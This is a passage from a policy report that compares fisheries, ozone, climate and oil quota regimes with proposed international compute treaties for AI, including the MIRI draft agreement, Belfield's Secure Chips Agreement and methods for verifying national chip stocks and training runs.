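The bigeye bans also applied to Equatorial Guinea, which was already a member, so joining did not protect a country that broke the rules. Later ICCAT rules require trade measures to be fair, non-discriminatory and consistent with World Trade Organization law.

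### The Montreal Protocol

The *1987 Montreal Protocol* (1987) set quotas that fell over time. The original version required industrialised countries to cut their use of the main CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, to half the 1986 level by the end of the century. Later amendments brought the deadline for ending most use forward to 1996. Developing countries with low use had until 2010. The amended protocol has separate schedules for other groups of chemicals, including methyl bromide and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs).

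Setting quotas was easier for CFCs than it is for tuna. Each country cut its use by the same percentage from its own past level, and the final quota was zero, so governments did not have to argue indefinitely about who deserved the largest share. A compute quota would probably lack this advantage, since no government wants to end its use of computers.

The treaty counts consumption as production plus imports minus exports. If a country makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 30, its consumption is 90 tonnes. Since 1993, exports to non-parties have not been subtracted. If the 30 tonnes went to a non-party, the exporter's consumption would be 120 tonnes, so the sale would use up quota it needed at home.

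Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, as published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), required parties to ban imports of the first controlled chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. In the original 1987 wording, also published by UNEP, the export ban applied only to developing-country parties, but the amended version applies to every party. Parties must also discourage exports to non-parties of the technology for making these chemicals and refuse new aid or insurance for such exports.

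A non-party can be exempted if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the controls and has submitted its data. A state can therefore keep its trade without joining if it accepts the same limits. A party that has not accepted the limits on a newer chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical.

Article 4 also required the parties to consider restricting goods made with the chemicals but not containing them. They later decided this was not feasible. A customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but a circuit board cleaned with CFCs may look like any other. An AI model trained with more compute than a treaty allowed would pose the same problem, because its answers would not reliably show how much compute was used to train it.

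When a party to the Montreal Protocol misses a target, an Implementation Committee of ten parties examines the case and makes recommendations to a meeting of all the parties. A country can report itself. The meeting can offer help, issue a warning or suspend some of the country's treaty rights, including its rights to trade. In 1995 Russia said that it could not meet the 1996 deadline. The parties limited its exports and asked for more information, while international funds helped pay for closing its CFC factories, which stopped production in 2000.

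Under the Montreal Protocol, countries report their own figures. The WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* describes mandatory licences for imports and exports of ozone-depleting chemicals. Scientists can check the figures independently because the chemicals reach the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although governments had reported almost no new production. Scientists used measurements in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

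### Why nearly every state joined the Montreal Protocol

Every UN member state has joined the Montreal Protocol. Barrett attributes this largely to the trade restrictions, and the incentives support his explanation. A small country that imported all its CFCs would lose its supply from members whether it joined or not, but if it stayed outside, it would lose that supply sooner and get no money to replace its equipment.

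Financial aid better explains why some large developing countries joined when they did. China and India could make their own CFCs, so a trade ban threatened them less. Both objected to paying for a problem that richer countries had mostly caused. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion of support. Aid cannot explain why the United States or Japan joined, since they pay into the fund.

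The slower schedule for developing countries made membership less burdensome, but it cannot have been the main attraction, because a state outside the treaty had no schedule at all. The compliance procedure probably mattered even less. A mild procedure may reassure a government that fears missing a deadline, but it is rarely why a government joins a treaty. Falling prices for substitutes and the health benefits of protecting the ozone layer also helped. The United States had good reason to cut its own use even if other countries did not cut theirs.

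The trade bans and the fund arrived so close together that their timing alone does not show how much each contributed to countries joining. More than 160 parties have since accepted the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits HFCs, although its ban on trade with non-parties will not begin until 2033. Many governments therefore did not need a ban already in force. They may still have joined partly because they knew one was coming, and developing countries could get aid for HFCs too. The best explanation is that the trade bans made staying outside unattractive, while the fund made joining acceptable to countries that might otherwise have resisted.

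### Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, limited most industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions for 2008–2012. A country that emitted too much could buy unused allowances from others. If it was still over its limit after a final chance to buy them, the treaty's Compliance Committee would deduct 1.3 tonnes from its next-period limit for every excess tonne and suspend its right to sell allowances.

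Canada's limit was about 2.8 billion tonnes over the five years, but it emitted roughly 3.5 billion. Without buying allowances, it faced a deduction of about:

0.7 billion × 1.3 = 0.91 billion tonnes

The Canadian government announced in December 2011 that it would leave the Kyoto Protocol. Its environment minister said that buying enough allowances to comply would cost about C$14 billion. The treaty required one year's notice, so the withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the 2008–2012 commitment period ended and long before the compliance committee could have judged Canada's final figures. Canada paid no penalty and faced no trade restrictions.

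A penalty that a state escapes by leaving adds to O, the avoided obligations in the formula for the cost of staying outside. The hypothetical state in the earlier example was 25 units worse off outside than inside. If it had broken a rule and faced a penalty of 30, it would gain 5 by leaving. A harsher penalty can therefore weaken a treaty, unless states would also lose enough by being outside it.

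Canada might have escaped the deduction without leaving. Japan and Russia remained parties but took on no limits for the second period, so the committee had no limit from which to deduct any excess emissions. A country that wanted a second limit could have negotiated a more generous one to offset the deduction. The United States never ratified the treaty and faced no consequence under it either.

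Leaving ICCAT or the Montreal Protocol would not let a state avoid penalties in the same way. A state that left ICCAT and kept overfishing could face an import ban, as Panama did, and a state that left the Montreal Protocol would face Article 4's trade restrictions on non-parties. An ICCAT member can avoid being bound by a new rule by formally objecting to it, but other members can still take its conduct into account when they next divide the catch.

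### OPEC and the departure of the United Arab Emirates

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), which has 11 members according to Khaleej Times' *Explained*, sets production quotas to influence the oil price. Since 2016 it has coordinated output with Russia and other producers in a larger group called OPEC+. OPEC's quotas are political commitments that no court or inspector can enforce.

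Compliance with OPEC quotas has been poor. In Good Authority's *OPEC the phantom menace*, the political scientist Jeff Colgan summarizes his own research, which found that members exceeded their quotas 96% of the time from 1982, when OPEC first set formal ones. He also found that countries did not slow their production after joining, and that changes in quotas did not reliably lead to changes in output. The research predates OPEC+, which may have done better. OPEC+ asks countries that overproduce to compensate with later cuts, but it has no penalty for those that don't. Connelly calls Iraq a chronic offender in *What Does the UAE's Departure Mean for OPEC+?* (2026).

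The United Arab Emirates (UAE) left both groups on 1 May 2026. Its state oil company said it could produce 4.85 million barrels a day, but the country's quota for May would have been just under 3.5 million. Connelly calculates that the UAE used only 66% of its capacity in 2025, compared with 77% for Saudi Arabia and 84% for Kuwait. The UAE therefore had a complaint about how the members divided the total, and leaving released it from the quota without penalty.

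An extra 1.35 million barrels a day would bring in $135 million a day at $100 a barrel, before costs and any fall in the price. The UAE has been unable to collect most of this so far because the Iran war has disrupted exports through the Strait of Hormuz. Its pipeline around the strait can carry at most 1.8 million barrels a day, according to EIA's *UAE’s exit from OPEC+ reduced the group’s share of crude oil production* (2026). Once exports recover, the UAE can pump as much as it likes while the remaining members hold back oil to support the price. An import ban on tuna is meant to prevent this kind of free-riding.

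Without the UAE, OPEC's share of world production in 2025 would have been 31% instead of 35%. A smaller membership makes the remaining members' cuts less effective, which gives them more reason to leave. Angola had already quit at the start of 2024 (The Straits Times, *OPEC+ set to keep oil output unchanged as Iran war, capacity rifts*, 2026), and Iraq has warned that it may follow unless its quota rises.

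Iraq's dispute is also about measurement. OPEC+ hired consultants to assess each member's capacity so that it could set quotas for 2027. They put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day, which Iraq said was too low. *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reports that the group postponed the plan on 29 November. *OPEC+ holds December oil output steady to support market stability* (Akpan, 2026) lists Iraq's required level for December as 4.431 million barrels a day. Iraq was therefore asking for more than about 90% of its assessed capacity.

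When quotas depend on capacity, each member gains from a high estimate of its own. The American energy agency put the UAE's effective capacity in 2025 at 4.2 million barrels a day, below the state oil company's later figure of 4.85 million, though the two may use different definitions. Negotiators dividing compute according to existing data centres could expect similar arguments about how much capacity each member has.

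Compliance with OPEC+ quotas is hard to judge in 2026. The Business Times' *Opec+ keeps December oil output targets steady ahead of tougher call* (2026) reports that most Gulf producers are pumping less than their targets. They could not export more during much of the war, so their low output is not evidence that the quotas have started to work.

### AI arrangements at the five steps

None of the AI arrangements completes the first step, so none can enforce a national quota. The table includes ICCAT for comparison. American chip licensing is one country's law, but it belongs here because it has the strongest effect on who gets chips.

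| | 1. Quantity allocated | 2. Measurement | 3. Finding of a breach | 4. Consequence | 5. Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICCAT | Tonnes of fish per member | Catch reports and trade documents | Members, after review by a committee | Smaller quotas; import bans as a last resort | Import bans on named countries |
| Pax Silica | None | None | No procedure | None in the declaration | No penalty |
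| WAICO | None | None | No procedure | None known | Any sovereign state may join |
| Testing network | None | Tests of models, not of countries' compute | No procedure | None | Free use of published methods |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | None; duties for companies | Company documents, official requests and model tests | European Commission | Fines or limits on sales | Foreign companies must comply to sell in the EU |
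| US–China dialogue | None | None announced | No procedure | None | No third state can join |
| US chip licensing | None agreed with buyers' governments | Supplier reports and checks on customers | US officials | Refused licences, penalties or blacklisting | Applies to foreign buyers without their consent |

The EU comes closest to the enforcement used in quota regimes, since the Commission can gather evidence, decide that a company has broken the law and fine it. Most AI arrangements among states cannot take any of these steps, because their members have made no measurable commitments.

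### Treaty findings, licence refusals and thresholds

When ICCAT finds that a member has exceeded its catch limit, it applies a rule that the member had a chance to debate. The member knew the limit in advance, can challenge the catch figures, and can expect the deduction from its quota to end. By contrast, an official may refuse a chip licence to a buyer that has broken no rule, simply because the official distrusts the buyer or its country's export controls.

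The bans on Belize, Honduras and Panama are a partial exception, since those countries had not accepted ICCAT's rules either. But ICCAT warned them a year before its members decided, and it told them how to regain access. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has named the factors it considers for Malaysia and the other four countries, but it has not said what would get a country off the list. A Malaysian company that cannot get chips has suffered a loss, but its country has not breached a quota.

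A national quota also differs from a licence threshold. If a treaty allowed a country to own compute equal to one million H100s, one more chip would put it in breach, whatever its reasons. With a licence, a data centre can exceed the American threshold of about 760 H100s. That threshold applies to each data centre separately, so it does not limit the total compute that Chinese companies can rent.

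The EU AI Act has another kind of threshold. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as having "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, *International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025). A company can train any number of such models if it fulfils the duties for each. The American cap on chips sold to China, set at half the amount shipped to American customers, looks more like a quota because it limits a quantity. But it binds exporters, rises with American demand, and does not count the chips China makes or already has.

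### What a compute quota would have to measure

Negotiators would first have to decide whether to limit chips or the work that chips do. Limiting chips is like limiting the number of fishing boats, while limiting their work is like limiting the catch. Boats are easier to count than fish, but a boat can stay in port or fish all year. A chip can likewise sit idle, answer customers' questions or train a dangerous model.

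A limit on training requires four kinds of information: how many chips a country has, where they are, who is using them for what, and how much computation goes into each training run. The amount of work depends heavily on the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for international agreements with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. An H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the upper figure takes:

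10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 290,000 chip-days

That is roughly 3,200 H100s for 90 days, or 9,700 for 30 days. With cooling and other equipment, 3,200 H100s might draw 4 or 5 megawatts, which many ordinary data centres exceed. A single H100 could reach the lower threshold of 10²¹ operations in about a month. Inspectors could plausibly watch large data centres, but not every computer with a good chip.

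The agreement would also have to define a training run. Researchers disagree about whether to count only a model's initial training or also later training and the computing power it uses when answering. If only initial training counted, a developer could do less of it and more of the other two. A fixed threshold would gradually allow stronger models as algorithms improve. Scholefield and colleagues report one suggestion to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months, which is far more often than most treaties change.

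Testing models directly would avoid some of these problems, since governments care about what a model can do. But small changes in a test's wording can change the result, and testers cannot think of every way a model might cause harm. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Tests also come after at least part of the training, which is too late for a government that wanted to prevent it.

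### Verification methods and their gaps

**Chip stocks.** A register could give each chip an identity at the factory and record every sale, much as trade documents track bluefin tuna. Inspectors could then check a random sample, which works well for chips on the register. If 1% of a country's declared chips were missing, checking 300 of them would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

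However, the sample cannot include chips that a country never declared. Estimates of smuggled chips and of Huawei's production vary widely, so it would be very uncertain at the start how many chips a new register was missing. Factory inspections could narrow the range for new chips, but China would have to let inspectors in, and the number of chips made before inspections began would remain uncertain.

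A trusted computer can verify roughly where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds of sending the signal, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply is weaker evidence, because the chip might be far away or have a poor connection.

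The method needs a secret code inside the chip that nobody can copy. Otherwise an owner could move the chip and have another machine answer from the old address. The owner can also disconnect the chip, which should raise suspicion but does not reveal where it went. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed software that could show a chip's location, but customers would choose whether to install it, and smugglers are unlikely to do so. Even if a chip is correctly located in Johor, a company in Shanghai may be using it.

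A cloud provider can see who pays for chips, how much power they draw and how much data passes between them. Training a large model usually involves thousands of chips exchanging data constantly, while copies of a finished model can run more independently. An inspector could use this difference to choose which data centres to examine more closely. The difference is becoming a less reliable signal because training now includes having models generate huge numbers of answers, and for much of that time the chips' activity resembles serving customers.

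Inspecting the code would settle more cases, but it could expose developers' trade secrets and governments' military secrets. A possible compromise is a sealed device that checks the work and reports only whether the work broke the rule. Both sides would have to trust the device, and neither the United States nor China is likely to accept one built by the other. Engineers have proposed jointly built devices, but no government has used one to enforce an international limit on compute.

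A developer could make a training run easier to check by saving copies of its model at regular points and keeping a record of the data. Inspectors would repeat a few short stretches of the training and see whether they got nearly the same result. This could catch a developer that trained for longer than it admitted. Inspectors would have to allow small differences, because exact results vary with the hardware and software, and they would need access to valuable data.

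A developer that hides the whole run leaves no record to check. To find the run, inspectors would have to account for nearly all the time that the country's chips spent working. A country with 100,000 H100s, for example, has 36.5 million chip-days a year, and a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 0.8% of them. Even if inspectors could account for 99% of the chip-days, the remaining 1% would be enough to hide one such run. If the limit were ten times higher, accounting for 99% would suffice, because a run of that size would take about 8%.

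Satellites, electricity records and whistleblowers could help find undeclared sites, at least large ones. Physical inspection can also work, although the Indonesian raid on Megaspeed's subsidiary came after someone had removed the chips. Outsiders have no equivalent of the air samples that revealed CFC-11 emissions, because training a model releases nothing that identifies the model.

These methods would be most useful together. An undeclared data centre might be missing from a register but show up in electricity records, and inspectors could then visit it. Today's measures are far more limited. American suppliers and data centres report to BIS, whose inspectors can check some foreign buyers, but no international body counts national stocks of AI chips or inspects training runs.

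A country outside a compute treaty would be even harder to check, because it would not have agreed to inspections or record-keeping. ICCAT's members could track Panama's bluefin because most of the world's bluefin catch ended up in Japan. But an outsider that already had enough chips could train and use a model at home, so nothing would cross a border where a member could count it.

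## Proposed compute treaties and their treatment of non-parties

Researchers have proposed several treaties with agreed limits, inspectors and consequences, which today's AI arrangements lack. No government has adopted one. The proposals differ most in how they treat a non-party, a state that has not joined and has no legal duties under the treaty. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has no penalty for non-parties. A draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, would let members destroy a non-party's AI hardware as a last resort.

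### The four designs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of MIRI's draft agreement, with commentary. The draft is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would run the agreement and try to bring in as many other states as possible.

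Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He modelled it on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members may export nuclear material only to states that accept international safeguards. Under the agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that an International AI Agency had found compliant with its safety rules.

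In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and co-authors proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify countries, not companies, for meeting international standards. As Scholefield and colleagues explain, a country could get a certificate only if it restricted trade in AI products with uncertified countries. Members could also stop exporting AI hardware to those countries.

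Scholefield and colleagues propose their own treaty, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Government AI safety institutes would examine every model above a compute threshold, both during and after development. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the member state would have to make the developer pause.

| | MIRI draft | Secure Chips Agreement | Certification system | Conditional AI Safety Treaty |
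|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members must | Ban large training runs and some AI research; declare chip clusters | Regulate leading developers; track advanced chips | Meet international standards; restrict AI trade with uncertified states | Audit models above a threshold; pause unacceptably risky ones |
| Who verifies | A technical body, plus American and Chinese inspectors and intelligence agencies | International AI Agency | International AI Organisation | AI safety institutes, accredited private auditors and perhaps an international inspectorate |
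| Non-parties are denied | AI chips and the equipment to make them | Large quantities of the most advanced AI chips | Members' markets for AI products, and possibly AI hardware | Nothing specified |
| How to join | No admission procedure | Show compliance with the agency's rules | Obtain a certificate | No procedure, but the US and China would have to be members |
| How to leave | 12 months' notice; give up or disable AI chips | No exit rule; a non-compliant state loses access to new chips | A state without a certificate faces the trade restrictions | No exit rule |

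Belfield and Trager make access depend on what a state does, so a government that meets the standards has a claim to be let in, which it does not have under Pax Silica.

### Training limits in the MIRI draft

The draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval, and smaller ones do not. A separate limit of 10²³ on further training of models that existed before the agreement is meant to stop developers from making them much more capable. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025, and many are open-weight, so they could not be recalled.

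Trager and co-authors also suggested starting regulation, though not a ban, at 10²⁴ FLOP. Belfield uses 10²⁶ FLOP, which he describes as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny, and expects this threshold to rise. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty lets the safety institutes set the threshold.

Under the MIRI draft, before a French company could train a model with 5 × 10²² operations, France would have to give the technical body all the training code and supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would then both have to approve the run in writing, and the company could use only methods on an approved list. This would give the United States and China each a veto over French developers, which is a heavy obligation for a country with an AI industry. A country whose developers never train above 10²² operations would give up much less.

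*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a parallel version that shares power more widely. It has the same training limits but a 15-seat council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and the other members elect ten more. If the agency does not respond to a proposed training run within 30 days, the run can usually go ahead. This version treats non-parties no better, but it gives states that join a vote.

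### Chip monitoring and the ban on sales

Members of the MIRI agreement would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and place it in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and have a total processing performance of 253,440. The American threshold for serving Chinese companies is about 47 times that performance. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10²² operations but two years to reach 10²⁴.

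Owners could keep their chips, though some would have to move small clusters into larger data centres and use them remotely. Members would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and factories that nobody could monitor would have to stop making chips.

The rules on sales depend on the buyer:

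- Members can normally buy AI chips, because the technical body starts from a presumption of approval.
- Members can buy chip-making equipment only if the United States and China both agree.
- Non-parties face a presumption of denial for both.

Chipmaking equipment gets stricter treatment because AI chips are useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing new ones. A state might otherwise join, build a chip industry and then withdraw.

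The draft also requires authorisation to sell non-parties any other chip made with 28-nanometre or finer technology. Manufacturers have used that technology since about 2011 for phones, routers and cars. There is no presumption of denial for these chips, but a non-party could need the treaty body's permission to import ordinary electronics components. If officials were slow or strict, this requirement could harm a small country more than losing access to AI chips would.

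Non-parties could still rent computing time in members' data centres, where inspectors would be watching. Scher and colleagues add that members could also cut off this access, along with access to finished models. A non-party's hospitals could therefore keep using AI only for as long as members allowed it.

### From refused trade to military action

Under the MIRI draft, members could refuse to sell chips to another state and could also coerce it by freezing, seizing or destroying what it already has. If a state appears to be working towards superintelligence, members would normally begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, they could take "protective actions", which include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and attacking AI hardware with military force.

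The draft requires these actions to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and members may not use them to take territory or change a government. The acting state must publicly explain its target and what would make it stop. Other members promise not to retaliate.

Two provisions weaken the limits on members' actions. First, any member can act alone, and the council reviews the action only afterwards. The council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself. Second, the draft assumes that any unauthorised run above the training limit is an attempt to build superintelligence. If a non-party used 640 H100s for 90 days to train a translation model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations, members could treat the run as grounds for action even if the developers had never thought about superintelligence.

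A state that withdraws from the agreement must, under supervision, either hand over its larger chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. It remains subject to protective actions afterwards. Unlike Canada, which lost nothing by leaving the Kyoto Protocol, the state would lose hardware it may have owned before it joined. These terms should discourage withdrawal, but they could also discourage a cautious government from joining.

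### Access to chips as an incentive

Belfield's proposed agreement would put pressure on non-parties only by refusing them trade in AI chips. It would cover fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so a non-party's car and phone makers would be unaffected. A state that failed to comply could keep using the AI chips it had and could buy new ones once it complied. Belfield expects the pressure to grow over time because chips become outdated within a few years, which makes them hard to stockpile.

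He would build up to this gradually. Members would first give each advanced chip an identity and record every sale, beginning with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Audits and on-chip security features would follow. Members would withhold chips from states outside the agency only after these steps.

One proposed feature would make a chip slow down or stop unless its digital certificate was regularly renewed. Belfield suggests this for smuggled chips. If members used it against a government that had bought its chips legally and later left the agreement, they would be remotely disabling that government's property, which would blur the line between refusing to trade and coercion.

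Scher and colleagues also treat chips as a reward, since members could own and make them without fearing a response. They mention security and access to AI infrastructure as other benefits. Scholefield and colleagues think trade and sharing the benefits of AI are the most promising incentives, but their treaty includes neither. A state that refused to join would lose nothing under the treaty's terms and would avoid its audits.

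### The certification system applied to one country

A hypothetical country sells AI services abroad for $400 million a year and makes a 20% profit, or $80 million. Customers in certified countries buy $350 million of these services, and customers in uncertified countries buy the rest. The country owns 10,000 AI chips and imports 2,000 a year to replace old ones. It uses 7,000 of its chips for customers in certified countries, 1,000 for other foreign customers and 2,000 at home.

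If the government refuses certification, sales to certified countries end and the country loses $70 million of profit a year. A ban on chip exports to it would take longer to cause harm, because the country can use the 7,000 chips that served the lost customers as replacements. It needs only 3,000 chips for its remaining customers and still has 4,000 working ones after three years. After four years it has 2,000, and must turn customers away or find another supplier.

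If certified countries stopped selling chips to a non-party but kept buying its services, the shortage would begin in the first year, because the non-party would still need all 10,000 chips. Adding the full value of the lost chips to the lost sales would count some of the damage twice, because most of the chips were needed to make those sales.

Now suppose that certification would cost $15 million a year in oversight and require the country to stop serving uncertified customers, who bring in $10 million of profit. In the cost formula, the lost sales to certified countries are a penalty (P), the oversight is an avoided obligation (O), and the profit from uncertified customers is a benefit of staying out (F). Leaving out the later chip shortage, the result in millions of dollars a year is:

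70 − 15 − 10 = 45

Refusal costs the country $45 million a year. If certified countries had bought only half of its exports, the penalty would be 40 and the profit it would give up by joining would also be 40:

40 − 15 − 40 = −15

It would then be $15 million better off outside. With these figures, certification pays only if certified countries buy at least about 59% of its exports. Exporters would therefore have little reason to join unless the first members included large customers.

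Members would also struggle to tell which products were made using uncertified AI. They could block an online service, but a furniture company's designs would look the same whichever model it had used.

### Whether members would control enough chips

All the proposals that deny chips to non-parties depend on members controlling the supply. Belfield points out that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the nuclear goods under international supply controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The key chip companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print these processors' finest circuits.

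Taiwan is an immediate difficulty because China would not accept it as a party. Scher and colleagues suggest following nuclear practice, in which Taiwan is outside the NPT but accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A similar arrangement would let the world's most important chip factories keep operating. It would also show that a government can avoid being treated as a non-party without signing.

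Control of the newest chips can make staying outside a treaty commercially costly without preventing dangerous training. A state that had to rely on Huawei would fall far behind commercially, but Huawei's 2026 output is still equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. About 320 H100s could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, and about 32,000 could reach 10²⁶ in the same time. Scher and colleagues likewise argue that the danger from hidden chips depends on their number, not their share of the world total.

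Smuggling also looks more serious than it did when Belfield wrote in September 2024. He described diversion as relatively small and insignificant, but Epoch AI's later estimate for China makes that doubtful. His other reply, that a fully independent Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away, remains more plausible because Huawei still lacks enough high-bandwidth memory.

### If the United States or China refused

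All four designs would probably fail if the United States refused to join. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could in theory withhold chips and equipment from the United States, but they depend on it for security and trade. The United States already has a large stock of chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

China's refusal to join would matter less to Belfield's proposal. He thought an agency made up of American allies was more likely than one that included China, because of the rivalry between the two countries, Chinese objections to export controls and fears of espionage. His Secure Chips Agreement would then mostly turn American chip controls into a rule shared by several governments. He argued that it would at least give China a way to regain access to advanced chips, which the controls in place when he wrote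 cut off completely. That comparison is out of date because China can now buy the H200 under licence. A strict version of the agreement could leave China with fewer chips than current American policy does.

The MIRI draft cannot work without China, which holds half the seats on the council. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause that did not extend worldwide would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. If China stayed outside, the draft's military threat would hardly be credible, because attacking a nuclear power's data centres could start a far worse conflict.

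A treaty without China would also encourage a second supply chain, because every country that members refused to supply would become a possible customer for Huawei. That foreign demand would give China another reason to build chip factories. If China joined, its factories would be inspected and non-parties would have no major seller left. The threat to cut off chips is therefore stronger in MIRI's proposal than in Belfield's, as long as the United States and China can agree.

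### Progress that needs less compute

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After three years, a model that once needed 10²⁴ operations would need:

10²⁴ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²²

A cluster of 16 H100s, too small to be monitored under the draft, could do that in about 27 days instead of two years. The draft therefore bans research into more efficient training and lets officials lower the thresholds quickly. Single discoveries can also speed up progress. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, is thought to have equaled about two years of ordinary progress.

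Non-parties would not have to obey the research ban. One of them could attract researchers who had lost their work in member countries and publish their findings. Each improvement those researchers made would weaken the effect of refusing to sell that country chips. Members could respond by lowering the limits, but then they would have to monitor smaller computers at home and refuse more kinds of chips to outsiders. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less justified if developers no longer needed huge data centres.

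### Consent and international law

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. None of the four proposals could therefore legally require a non-party to limit its training or admit inspectors. Members can still refuse to trade with a non-party unless they have promised otherwise.

Most countries belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules generally forbid bans on imports and exports and require members to treat one another equally. A compute treaty that restricted trade with WTO members outside the treaty would need to qualify for an exception, either for measures that protect human life or for essential security interests.

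An earlier WTO dispute over shrimp could serve as a precedent for the certification system. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body faulted an American import ban meant to protect sea turtles, partly because it pressed other countries to copy American rules. The United States made the ban more flexible, and the Appellate Body accepted it in 2001. A ban on uncertified AI products would probably have a better chance of surviving a WTO challenge if the certifying organisation accepted different national systems that worked equally well and helped poorer states to qualify.

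Treaty members that refuse to sell chips to non-parties would more naturally rely on the WTO's security exception. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled in a case between Ukraine and Russia that panels can review whether an emergency in international relations exists. The United States rejects such review. China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022, but no ruling is known. The Appellate Body has lacked enough judges to hear appeals since 2019, so a government that loses a case can stall it by appealing. Trade law might influence how members write a ban, but it would probably not stop one.

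The legal objection to military action is more serious. Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". They argue that superintelligence could emerge too quickly for states to wait. Many lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but a training run is not an armed attack, and it may be unclear whether it would ever lead to one. Members would promise not to call such a strike aggression, but that promise would not bind the state they attacked.

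The cited precedents do not settle how a compute treaty could treat non-parties. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, but Iran was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and the strikes show only that states sometimes use force in this way. The sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test are a better model. North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the NPT, but the UN Security Council can bind every UN member. Parties to a compute treaty could seek sanctions through the council too, although any of its five permanent members could veto them.

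### Whether the burden is fair

Belfield expects critics to compare his agreement to the NPT, which they accuse of unfairly dividing the world into states that may have a dangerous technology and states that may not. He replies that American chip controls already affect the whole world and are likely to continue, so his plan would at least give excluded states a way back. This is a reasonable answer for Malaysia, because the United States has put it on a list of five countries without telling it how to get off. But the reply shows only that the present division may be worse than the one he proposes, which could still be unfair.

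Scher and colleagues have a stronger moral argument. Their draft treaty would deny chips to non-parties "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". If one country's superintelligence could kill everyone, that country would also be imposing a risk on billions of people without their consent. Someone who accepts that superintelligence could do this has good reason to put safety before a non-party's freedom to train AI models.

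The argument for sabotage is weaker near the draft treaty's compute limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10²⁴ operations, below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, to leave a safety margin. A non-party that slightly exceeded it could face sabotage over a model they would probably consider safe. Refusing to sell that country more chips would be much easier to defend, because members could reverse the decision if they were wrong.

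## The case for and against joining

People who disagree about joining an AI arrangement are often thinking of different costs, which may involve chips, votes, inspections or an angry trading partner. Five positions cover most of the debate, and several can be true of the same country. Malaysia, for example, might lose technology by staying out of a coalition but lose more by joining.

### Outsiders lose essential technology

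*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) warns that many American allies risk being "left behind". It argues that AI infrastructure will shape the balance of power, that no democracy can build enough of it alone, and that democracies would build more by pooling their electricity, capital and supply chains. In 2025 the United States had around 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute, and the EU had less than 5%.

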